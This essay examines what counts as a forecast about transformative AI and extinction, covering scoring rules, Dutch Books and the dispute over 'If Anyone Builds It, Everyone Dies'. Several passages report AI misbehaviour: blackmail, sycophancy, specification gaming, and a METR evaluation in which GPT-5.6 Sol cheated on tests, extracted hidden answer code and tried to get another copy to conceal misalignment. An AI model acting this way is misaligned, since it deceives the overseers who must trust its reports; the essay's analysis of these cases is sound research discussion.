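# What counts as a forecast when predicting transformative AI and catastrophe

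## What forecasts are and how they are scored

A forecast is a statement about the future that commits its author to some outcomes being more likely than others. Few people argue over the wording of weather forecasts or bookmakers' odds, because the outcome is soon known and forecasters can be judged against it. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are more disputed. Some researchers expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some also fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They express these views in several forms, and critics reply that some of these forms aren't predictions at all.

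### One event in five forms

Here are five claims a person might make about a single event, AI causing human extinction before 2100. The numbers and details are invented for illustration.

1. A dated yes-or-no claim: AI will cause human extinction before 2100.
2. A probability: there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100.
3. A probability distribution over years: the chance is 1% by 2040, 4% by 2060 and 10% by 2100.
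4. A scenario: in 2031 a company hands its research over to AI systems, by 2036 such systems run most of the economy, and in 2041 they release a pathogen that kills everyone.
5. An eventual claim: if companies go on building more powerful AI, it will sooner or later kill everyone.

The dated claim is the easiest to refute. If anyone is alive on 1 January 2100, its author was wrong.

Philosophers call a degree of belief expressed as a probability a credence. Someone whose credence in human extinction is 10% accepts that humanity may go extinct or survive, but cannot consistently call the risk negligible or take a bet that makes sense only if the chance is one half. People in AI circles informally call a person's credence that AI causes an existential catastrophe their p(doom). They often quote it with no period or conditions attached, so a listener cannot tell whether it covers ten years or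 a thousand. Some forecasts do specify a period. On Metaculus, an online platform whose users give probabilities for future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known, the user jzima (2017) asked for the probability of extinction from any cause in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*. In October 2025, the combined answer of about 1,800 forecasters was 1%.

Giving a distribution over years commits an author to more than giving a single probability does, and some of those commitments apply before the final year. Suppose an author gives a 10% chance of human extinction this century, with 4 of those percentage points before 2060. If people are still here in 2060, 6 of the remaining 96 points are on extinction, so the author should give about a 6% chance for the rest of the century. An author who still says 10% without new evidence has abandoned the earlier forecast. Distributions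 are also easy to misread when they are conditional, meaning that they apply only if a stated condition holds. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) asks when the last human would die. At one point, the median answer from 66 forecasters was March 2046. A person who accepts that median but thinks the condition has only a 4% chance of holding gives a 2% chance of extinction from AI by March 2046.

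A scenario usually describes one course of events among many. Its author seldom means it literally. A literal reading would rule out almost everything else, since a one-year delay in any step would make the scenario false. Until the author gives the scenario a probability or says which steps matter, readers know only that the author thinks this course is possible.

Events could confirm the eventual claim, but survival to any particular date, whether 2100 or 3000, could not refute it. It rules out only futures in which people keep building more powerful AI and never die of it.

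### Resolution

Resolution means deciding, by rules fixed in advance, whether a forecast event happened. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask for defined terms, an explicit date or period, an authoritative source, instructions for borderline cases and a fallback in case the source stops publishing. They also recommend the Clairvoyance Test, which they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could really see the future could say definitively whether the event happened. The guidelines give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that has trouble passing, because even a clairvoyant would need to know what counts as a goal and how to tell one kind of goal from another.

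Human extinction does fairly well on this test. Whether AI caused it is harder to judge. A clairvoyant who foresees a nuclear war that began after an AI system misread a radar signal would have to ask whether that counts. The broader term "existential catastrophe" does worse because the loss must be permanent, and no judge can confirm permanence at any particular date. Question writers therefore often use a measurable substitute. The questions in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, define a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years, and near extinction as a catastrophe that also brings the fall to at least 95% within 25 years. Transformative AI also needs a measurable substitute, since "about as much as the industrial revolution" is not a specific quantity. One could ask instead whether the growth of world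 output will pass a stated figure by a stated year, though that is a slightly different question.

Even careful questions sometimes end without anyone receiving a score. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question made no provision for them, or when one of its assumptions broke. It also annuls conditional questions if their condition is never met. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that the risk grows with the time span, because the world has longer to change in ways that leave the question without a clear answer. For example, a media outlet that was supposed to settle the matter may no longer exist.

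Metaculus also warns against questions that have a way to resolve "yes" but no clear way to resolve "no". A claim that something will happen eventually has this problem. It can still be true and meaningful, but nobody can score it as it stands.

### Calibration and scores

Once a batch of questions has resolved, we can check the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequencies of events. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events they give a 20% probability happen. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, and it isn't enough on its own to judge a forecaster. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, pair it with sharpness, the degree to which a forecast concentrates its probability on few outcomes. Their example is a forecast of the temperature in Seattle on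 4 July based only on past temperatures on that date. This forecast is calibrated by construction, but it would be the same whether or not a heatwave was coming.

A scoring rule combines the two virtues in one number. The Brier score takes its name from the author of a 1950 paper which, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Let *p* be the stated probability, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is then

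(*p* − *y*)²

and lower is better. The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever in fact happened. It is minus the logarithm of that probability, and again lower is better. (Some authors, and Metaculus, flip the signs so that higher is better.)

Suppose one forecaster gives an event 70% and another gives it 95%. Their penalties, using natural logarithms, are these:

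| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

Under both rules, the forecaster who gave the higher probability does better if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't. The two rules differ most at the extremes. A Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens is infinite. In a milder example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 in logarithmic score if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't.

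A scoring rule is proper if no report gives a forecaster a better expected score than their true credence, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. Both rules are strictly proper. For example, if a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and reports 70%, their expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The table repeats the calculation for two other reports and adds a rule that looks just as reasonable, in which the penalty is the absolute difference between *p* and *y*.

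| Report, when the true credence is 70% | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty | Expected distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.32 |

Under the first two rules honesty is cheapest. Under the distance rule, which *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives as an example of an improper one, the forecaster gains by exaggerating, and gains most by claiming certainty, where the expected penalty falls to 0.30. For the Brier score a little algebra shows why this cannot happen. If the true credence is *q* and the report is *p*, the expected penalty is

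*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term reflects how uncertain the forecaster is about the event, and the reported probability does not affect it. The second is the penalty for reporting a probability other than the one the forecaster believes, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

The zero-one score, which is much closer to how people argue in newspapers, counts a forecast as right if it fell on the correct side of 50% and wrong otherwise. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes it as proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the same score to any two forecasts on the same side of 50%. A person who gives extinction a 1% chance and a person who gives it 40% score the same, although they would presumably want very different policies.

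### Why one outcome settles little

Propriety concerns expected scores, and the score on a single event can be far from the expected one. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance also gives a 30% chance that it won't happen. A single outcome can contradict a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

Evidence about which forecaster is better builds up slowly. Suppose two forecasters predict a series of unconnected events, each with a true chance of 70%. One says 70% every time and the other says 95% every time. After one event, the overconfident forecaster has a 70% chance of having the better Brier score. After ten, that chance is about 15%, because at least nine of the events must happen. After a hundred, it is well under 1%. Metaculus tells its users that scores on individual questions are not very informative. Gneiting and Raftery note that two forecasters' scores are directly comparable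 only if both answered exactly the same questions, since some things are harder to predict than others. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is.

Forecasts of rare events are even harder to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12%. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, the evidence will favour the sceptics' estimate by a factor of only 1.25, because they thought that outcome 99.88% likely and the concerned group thought it 80%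 likely. An observer who initially considered the two estimates equally likely to be right would end up about 56% confident in the sceptics' estimate. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group's estimate by a factor of more than 160, but waiting for one is not an acceptable way to test the forecasts.

### What makes this subject hard

The usual remedy is to collect more outcomes, but three features of the subject make this difficult. The first is that no AI system has ever caused human extinction, so a forecaster has no past frequency to start from and has to argue about which other cases are similar enough to supply one.

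Another difficulty in scoring forecasts is delay. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks, described in its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median expert gave human extinction from any cause by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The superforecasters had earned that title on short-term questions, but this one can't be scored until 2100, when most of the participants will be dead.

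The last feature is that the outcome may leave nobody to score the forecast. If forecasters are scored only in futures where humanity survives, the only Brier penalty they can receive on an extinction question is *p*², so the scoring rule is no longer proper and their best report is 0% whatever they believe. A Metaculus user, half in jest, recommended the lowest possible probability as the optimal strategy, and a reader of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* worried that other users took such advice seriously. Someone replied there that hardly anyone can expect to benefit, because the user would have to be alive in 2100, on a platform that still existed, and still care about the points, and put the chance of all this at about 1 in 10,000. That seems right, but if the reward for misreporting is negligible, so is the reward for accuracy. Unless someone finds a way to score the forecast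 without waiting for the outcome, the only remaining reason to report honestly is the forecaster's own conscientiousness.

People who have thought about these difficulties disagree about what follows from them, and five positions stand out:

- A statement is a forecast only if it names a date and says what would show it to be wrong.
- A probability for an event that can happen only once is already a forecast, because it commits its author to definite odds and to changing them as evidence comes in.
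- Probabilities of human extinction, whatever one calls them, rest on too little to guide policy.
- A person can have good grounds for predicting where the development of AI will end without being able to say when.
- A detailed scenario can be a forecast, because it sets out a connected course of events that readers can compare with what happens year by year.

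## The case for counting only dated, checkable statements

Under the strictest of the five positions, a statement counts as a forecast only if its author gives a date and specifies what would show it to be wrong. Defenders of this position object to other statements because nobody can find out whether their authors know anything, not necessarily because they think the statements are false. The idea is older than the debate about AI. Its defenders rely most on a philosopher and a political scientist, who support different halves of it.

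### Prediction and prophecy

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "All copper conducts electricity" is falsifiable because we could find a piece that doesn't. No observation could contradict "Somewhere there is a metal that doesn't conduct", because however many metals we test, there might be another. "Sooner or later AI will kill everyone" is also unfalsifiable. Popper's standing among scientists helps to explain why "unfalsifiable" is such a damaging word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes the physicist Hermann Bondi's claim that there was no more to scientific method than Popper had said.

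Popper also attacked the belief that history moves by knowable laws towards a fixed end. He argued that what people come to know shapes history and that no society can predict scientifically what it will know later, so nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that new knowledge will influence it. In a 1957 preface, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he allowed that economists and others can still test their theories by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Expecting a rent cap to reduce the number of flats on offer is a prediction in this sense, whereas announcing that capitalism is bound to collapse is prophecy.

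This distinction gives the strict position only limited support, because it doesn't depend on dates. A conditional prediction can be good science without a date, and a prophecy is still a prophecy if its author adds "before 2100". If Popper's argument is sound, it also counts against dated forecasts of transformative AI, including forecasts that it is a long way off, because its arrival depends so heavily on what people will discover. Critics can use Popper to argue that a claim must be open to refutation, but they need another argument for requiring a date.

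### How pundits avoid being wrong

According to Cato Unbound, Philip Tetlock recruited some 280 anonymous volunteers for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), among them economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each expert rated how likely three possible outcomes of an event were, from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For example, the outcomes might be economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The three outcomes covered every possibility, so an expert could not later claim to have meant something else. The project ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could see which outcomes occurred.

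Tetlock had to collect forecasts in this way because commentators seldom produce any that he could score. In an interview with Big Think, he says that famous pundits "virtually never make falsifiable forecasts", and that we therefore know almost nothing about their track records. If a columnist writes that tensions may well rise in the coming period, neither a rise nor the lack of one can prove the columnist wrong. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, sees considerable truth in the idea that vagueness is "an essential survival skill" for people who must keep their credibility with fellow believers in a surprising world. He is harsher in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. In a passage that *Book review expert political judgment* (2019) reproduces, he writes that experts who have done well without accountability would have to be "exceptionally honest or masochistic" to volunteer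 for a test. He also expected that if fair rating systems appeared, partisans would soon set up fake ones to flatter their own side.

Tetlock's claims about what vagueness does rest on his observation of public commentary, not on the ratings from the 280 experts, because the study's design removed vagueness. The study does show what experts say after they have committed themselves and turned out wrong. The defences that CXO Advisory lists from the book include bad luck, the close call (it nearly happened) and being "off on timing" (it hasn't happened yet, but it will). The last of these is the reason for wanting a date. If an expert predicts that a government will fall by 1995 and it survives, the expert may go on believing that it will fall, and may even be right, but a scorer can record that the forecast failed.

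Tetlock's remedy is the forecasting tournament, in which people give explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes within well-defined periods. This standard is more sensible than one that admits only yes-or-no claims, because a 30% forecast can also count towards a track record.

### The charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The best-known recent attempt to apply such a standard to AI is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training methods like today's will give AI systems preferences very different from ours, and that once such systems are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Grammatically,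 the title is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed, but nobody would want to test it by building superintelligence.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answer on behalf of people whom the book accuses of endangering the world. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a stake in the outcome. Their argument about testing goes roughly like this:

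1. Nobody can observe a superintelligence yet, so a prediction about one is credible only if it follows from a theory that has evidence behind it.
2. A theory of this kind gets evidence by making predictions about existing systems that could turn out wrong.
3. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no such predictions, because its authors can reconcile it with whatever existing systems do.
4. So their prediction about superintelligence isn't credible.

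The first premise is that a theory only about future superintelligence, with no testable predictions about earlier systems, is what Barnett and colleagues call "functionally unfalsifiable". They say it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. People could refute such a theory by building a superintelligence and living alongside it for a century, but they couldn't use that test to decide whether to build one.

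Barnett and colleagues spend most of their effort on the third premise, beginning with good behaviour. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations unlike anything in the training data, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues think the theory would most naturally predict such plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that chatbots are noisy evidence. Their makers trained them to imitate people and seem friendly, so a chatbot's claim to be friendly is weak evidence that it is, and many different goals could lead a system to act nicely for now. Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning would justify suspecting anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and without specific evidence of a plot we sensibly ignore the second possibility.

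Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour by AIs as support for their theory of "alien drives", listing six kinds of incident as just what it predicts. They include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people, xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT flattering its users excessively after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are distinctly human, so these incidents fit a theory of human-like drives better. They say this habit of claiming a fit after the event goes back further. On their account, Yudkowsky and Soares did not expect today's language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots), or expect such models to be easy to make friendly, but then maintained that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

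Yudkowsky and Soares also limit what a test can show by dividing the future into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after. They say that safety methods must work on the first try once that line is crossed, and if so, no amount of earlier success is very reassuring. Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world, and expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range where people can find faults and correct them. They conclude that the book's method is closer to theology than to science because it didn't begin with observations, whereas even the false belief in a flat Earth did.

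Two of these complaints conflict, because a theory can't fail tests and also be untestable. If the theory most naturally predicts plots that nobody has seen, it has made a prediction that has done badly. If the six incidents favour human-like drives, they are evidence against alien ones. The essay is therefore more convincing as a criticism of how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence than of what their theory says. Popper took a similar view of Marxism, which he thought had started with real predictions and became unfalsifiable when its followers reinterpreted the theory to fit events.

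The cookie analogy is also weakened by leaving out the training. If the office paid the coworker for every batch and fired anyone who brought none, the cookies would be much weaker evidence of generosity, though they still wouldn't be evidence of poison.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that Barnett and colleagues had attacked a weak version of the argument. The reader wrote that an AI need not have alien preferences to be dangerous, since a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Another reader replied that this was a different argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject. Both have a point, but critics will find a theory hard to test if its supporters can drop a central premise when it is challenged, even if each supporter is being reasonable.

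### Predictions on the way to doom

Barnett had made a more constructive demand earlier, in a comment on MIRI's communications strategy. As he understood it, several people at MIRI put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause, while he put it below 20%. He argued that a model of the world good enough to support such confidence should also yield novel predictions about the years before the catastrophe, which other people could use to check the model. As far as he knew, MIRI had not made any major prediction of this kind in 20 years that had come true.

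A forecaster can meet this standard without naming the year of extinction or predicting everything that comes before it. Another participant in the same exchange compared the forecaster to an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth. The astronomer can say where observers will see the asteroid before it hits, though perhaps not what colour it is. Barnett thought Yudkowsky's reply, that endpoints are easier to predict than the points between, was a cop-out.

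The word "novel" excludes a good deal, because predicting something that specialists already know happens isn't much evidence of special insight. Some people credit MIRI with foreseeing that AI systems would find ways to satisfy the letter of their instructions and miss the purpose. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum responded by citing a paper from 1998. In that paper, a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for heading towards a goal, but not penalised for heading away, rode in circles around its starting point. In a similar experiment from 2004, a Lego robot that was supposed to follow a track learned to drive forwards and then backwards along one straight stretch.

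MIRI has a better claim to credit for expecting very powerful AI when many people dismissed the idea. That supports the first half of "AI is coming and it will kill everyone", but the second half needs support from separate predictions.

### When nobody can run the test yet

The most direct defence of the book is that the evidence its critics want cannot exist yet. S.K., who annotated the essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that no known AI model could live independently of humans or take over. A model that tried would gain nothing, so the absence of attempts is little evidence of what a more capable one would do. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that many arguments about AI risk must rely on logic, because there are good reasons to think the behaviour will appear only in very capable systems. When researchers produce an early example, people dismiss it as artificial.

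An untested claim can still be meaningful and true. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and no detector registered one until 2015. Physicists were right not to treat the prediction as meaningless in the meantime, and they had reason to take it seriously, partly because the theory behind it had passed other tests, including measurements of how starlight bends near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse. Barnett is asking for a similar test of the theory behind a claim that nobody can check yet. Such a claim may well be true, but without some test of the theory, its author has a hard time justifying a probability of 80% or more.

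Evidence from current AI systems can be hard to interpret. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning aims its developers did not intend. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported fairly overt misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

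METR's reasoning resembles what Barnett and colleagues object to, in that it treats bad behaviour as reassuring and good behaviour as a warning, but METR also says what would help settle the matter. Learning whether models had become better behaved or better at hiding bad behaviour would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which a conventional test before release doesn't provide. METR's worry is therefore checkable in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares could weaken much of the criticism by describing a similar check whenever they discount a piece of good behaviour.

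### The same demand on optimists

"AI will be safe" is also a claim about systems that don't exist. S.K. points out that anyone who rejects the book's argument has to believe that ultrapowerful AI is impossible, that developers can make it safe by testing weaker versions, or that the good behaviour of weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. Friendly chatbots don't establish any of these. Barnett and colleagues believe that repeated testing and correction will keep working because they have worked from GPT-1 to GPT-5. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but they don't say what result from a current system would make them give it up.

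Extinction from AI would refute the optimist's claim that "AI will never kill everyone", while the pessimist's claim that it eventually will has no such test. This gives the optimist an advantage in logic but not in practice, since nobody would be left to observe the refutation. Barnett's own figure of less than 20% covers a stated period, but it is no easier to score than MIRI's.

Two readers of the essay tried to make their disagreement checkable. The optimist put the chance that a single AI or person would gain more power than everyone else combined within ten years below 0.001%, though he admitted that this bound was "just a guess". He offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines for AI. An ordinary bet is useless to the pessimist because the winnings would be worthless after a catastrophe, so they discussed one in which the optimist would pay $1,000 immediately and get back $2,000,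 adjusted for stock market growth, if nothing drastic had happened by the end of 2034. The pessimist postponed the matter for a month or two before they had settled the terms. The bet would have tested their disagreement about timing, but the pessimist had already remarked that the real disagreement was about whether the essay's argument was sound.

Barnett can reply that the burden of proof isn't equal, because past technologies have a good record and the starting probability of doom should therefore be low. He may be right, but his argument assumes that superintelligence resembles cars, planes and electricity closely enough for their record to count, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Requiring dates and tests can't settle who is right, and if applied evenly, it rules out both sides' most important claims.

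### Checkable questions that stop mattering

Even if everyone stated only dated, checkable forecasts, they would still have to choose which ones to make. *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), a question on Metaculus, looks like a model of the strict approach. Three expert interviewers set a two-hour exam for a machine and three graduate students from leading universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. A disinterested third party marks the answers blind. The question resolves "yes" if the machine outscores at least two of the students before 2040.

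The median forecast on Anthony's question was 54% in April 2021, according to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It had reached about 98% by October 2024, and in November 2025, with some 2,800 forecasters, it was 96%. The forecasters were agreeing about a two-hour exam, not about whether machines will soon match human intelligence. Exams suit language models unusually well, and a system could beat the students while being unable to carry a piece of office work through several weeks. In 2016 the exam may have seemed a good stand-in for what people cared about. By the time the forecast neared certainty, people could learn little from it about whether AI could do most people's jobs, let alone whether it would endanger them.

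A contributor to *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, by a group of experienced forecasters, wanted to forecast existential risk directly, because such a risk could arise before any system met the agreed definition of artificial general intelligence. The contributor also mentioned a clearer question, which Barnett had written for Metaculus, about the year in which world energy consumption will first exceed 130% of its level in every earlier year. Any competent statistician could resolve that question. But economic effects will probably lag behind the most advanced systems, which may also be the most dangerous, so a catastrophe could come while energy consumption still looked normal.

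Measurements can lose their meaning in the same way. METR is known for its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is an estimate of how long people would take to do the tasks that an AI completes half the time, not how long the AI can keep running. GPT-5.6 Sol spoiled the measurement by exploiting flaws in the tests. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated such attempts.

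| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A forecaster might have predicted in January 2026 that METR would report a horizon above 24 hours for an OpenAI model by the end of June. That forecast has a date, a number and a source, yet it is wrong according to the first row and right according to the other two. A careful question writer would have specified METR's standard method, and the forecast would then be indisputably wrong. But METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of what the model can do, so the forecaster would have been marked wrong because of an unreliable number.

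METR still had to say how capable the model was. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. A defender of the strict position can reply that people who write forecasting questions should learn from such cases, ask several questions at once, and replace those that stop being informative. Tetlock's evidence about vague pundits is a strong reason to follow that advice. But each time, someone has to decide which questions are no longer informative and what would be a better guide to the danger, and that decision can't be checked on a set date.

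## The case for counting a probability about a one-off event

If you roll a fair die many times, about one roll in six comes up six. Many people think all probabilities are frequencies like this. If they are right, a 10% chance of human extinction before 2100 makes no sense, because this century will happen only once. Defenders of such numbers reply that a probability expresses how strongly somebody believes something. On their view, a person who says 10% has made a forecast, even if nobody ever scores it, because she has committed herself to definite odds and to changing them as evidence comes in.

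### What a credence commits a person to

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out this view in the 1920s and 1930s. De Finetti's slogan, "Probability does not exist", comes from a 1974 preface that the blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* annotates. He meant that a probability is how sure a person is of something, not a property of the world that we can measure like temperature. We can find out how sure people are by asking which bets they would accept.

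A probability can make sense even if the event is never repeated. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if people land on Mars before 2050 and nothing otherwise. If Ann's credence in a landing is 15%, she should consider $15 a fair price and be as willing to buy the ticket at that price as to sell it.

The view has substance because some sets of prices are worse than others. The worse sets allow a bookmaker to make a Dutch Book, a collection of bets that guarantees one side a net loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the simplest case, in which a person gives a probability of 51% to a statement and 51% to its denial. She will pay $1.02 for a pair of tickets, one on each, that together pay exactly $1.

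Most incoherence is less obvious than that. Suppose Ann gives 10% to a first landing before 2040 and 10% to a first landing in the 2040s, but only 15% to a first landing before 2050. A bookmaker sells Ann a ticket on each of the two shorter periods for $10 and buys one from her on the whole period for $15, which leaves her $5 down. If people first land in either period, she collects $100 on one ticket and owes $100 on the one she sold. If they don't, no ticket pays, so she loses $5 either way.

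The Dutch Book theorem states that a bookmaker can always find bets like these against someone whose prices break the rules of probability. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that no such bets exist if the prices obey the rules (given some restrictions on which bets count).

It is less clear what this proves about rational belief, because incoherence needn't cost anyone money. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Ann can refuse to bet, or never meet a clever bookmaker. A foolish bookmaker might even take the opposite side of every bet, giving her a certain gain of $5. A better reading, closer to what Ramsey and de Finetti had in mind, is that the bets expose an inconsistency. The two tickets Ann bought pay in exactly the same circumstances as the one she sold, yet she values the pair at $20 and the single ticket at $15, so she would be contradicting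 herself even if nobody gambled.

A person's betting prices can also differ from her beliefs. Someone who must quote odds on a mathematical statement may do best to quote 0% or 100%, because she knows it is either provable or refutable but has no idea which. And a ticket that pays out on human extinction is worth nothing to its holder, however likely she thinks extinction is. It seems best to treat bets as evidence of a credence, not as its definition.

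Probabilities can be coherent without being accurate. A person who gives human extinction by 2100 a 99% chance and survival 1% is coherent, and so is a person who gives the reverse. This is a common and correct objection to the betting argument, but it bears only on whether we should trust the number, because even a very inaccurate forecast is still a forecast.

### Why not just say "unlikely"?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, defends giving numerical probabilities for events that don't repeat and are hard to model. He first argues that words can be too vague. Experts hired by space agencies might report that a Mars landing before 2050 is "very unlikely". But the same phrase would describe reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, even though Pluto might take only a great deal of luck and Andromeda would take new physics.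 We could invent more phrases and try to agree on what they mean, but a percentage is clearer, and an agency might well act differently if the chance of a Mars landing is 5% than if it is 25%.

Alexander defends percentages against the criticism that they imply more precision than anyone has. He cites studies finding that people who often use probabilities tend to be well calibrated, and that the second digit in a superforecaster's number adds information. Events given a 23% chance, for example, happen closer to 23% of the time than to 20%. Studies like these can only use questions that have resolved, so they don't show whether the 3 in a 23% chance of extinction adds any information.

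However, the argument about language doesn't depend on them. "Very unlikely" rests on the same evidence as "5%" and is harder to interpret. If the experts' 5% isn't a forecast because the event happens only once, their "very unlikely" isn't one either, which hardly anyone believes.

### What 50% means

Alexander's second argument concerns three coins. The first is fair, and you suspect that the second is biased but don't know which way. The third might actually be a die, a roulette wheel or a presidential election, whose outcomes someone has labelled "heads" or "tails" without telling you which are which. In each case, the probability of heads is 50%. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes rather than how much the speaker knows. An ordinary word like "no" doesn't show how much the speaker knows either. He answers "no" when asked whether vaccines cause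 autism and whether drinking monkey blood does, although the first answer rests on dozens of excellent studies and the second on the fact that nobody has ever suggested it.

Benny Chugg and Vaden Masrani discuss Scott Alexander's essay in their podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*. They call it "insane" for 50% to mean both that two outcomes are equally likely and that the speaker has no idea, and they say it is Alexander's usage that cripples communication.

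They have a point about what the listener misses. Suppose you think the second coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and can't tell which. If you toss it once and it lands heads, your probability for heads on the next toss should rise from 50% to 82%. After the same result with the fair coin, it should stay at 50%. Someone who has heard only "50%" can't tell whether your probability will change. Alexander answers that the listener can ask. That works in conversation, but not so well for a published table of p(doom)s.

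The objection is stronger when the speaker has no odds in mind. A person who says "fifty-fifty" to mean that she has no idea might buy a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens for $20, and sell one for $80, but refuse to trade at any price in between. She doesn't have a credence of 50%, and her number isn't a forecast, although it looks like one. A person who would take either side of a bet at even odds has made a forecast, even if she knows very little.

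I think most readers will find that Alexander goes too far when he adds that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should give it a 50% chance.

The three coins get their 50% from symmetry, since someone assigned the labels arbitrarily, but "AI destroys the world" and "AI doesn't" aren't arbitrary labels. Suppose we divide the future into three outcomes: AI kills everyone, AI ruins civilisation but leaves survivors, and AI does neither. A person with zero knowledge has as much reason to give 50% to each of these. A bookmaker could then sell her a $50 ticket on each outcome, and she would lose $50 overall whatever happened, because only one ticket would pay out its $100. But nobody has zero knowledge, and Alexander himself goes on to say that we know a good deal, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new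 way of cracking walnuts.

### What skilled forecasters' numbers have

For his third argument, Alexander supposes that Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gives Joe Biden a 17% chance of being impeached. The group's numbers are well calibrated, and other good forecasters working independently would arrive at something close to 17%. The number rises when impeachment becomes more likely and falls when it becomes less likely. An oil trader who relied on such numbers would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander thinks it is natural to call a number with these properties "the chance of the thing happening". If anyone objects to that name on metaphysical grounds, he is happy to call it a "shmrobability", as long as they treat it the same way.

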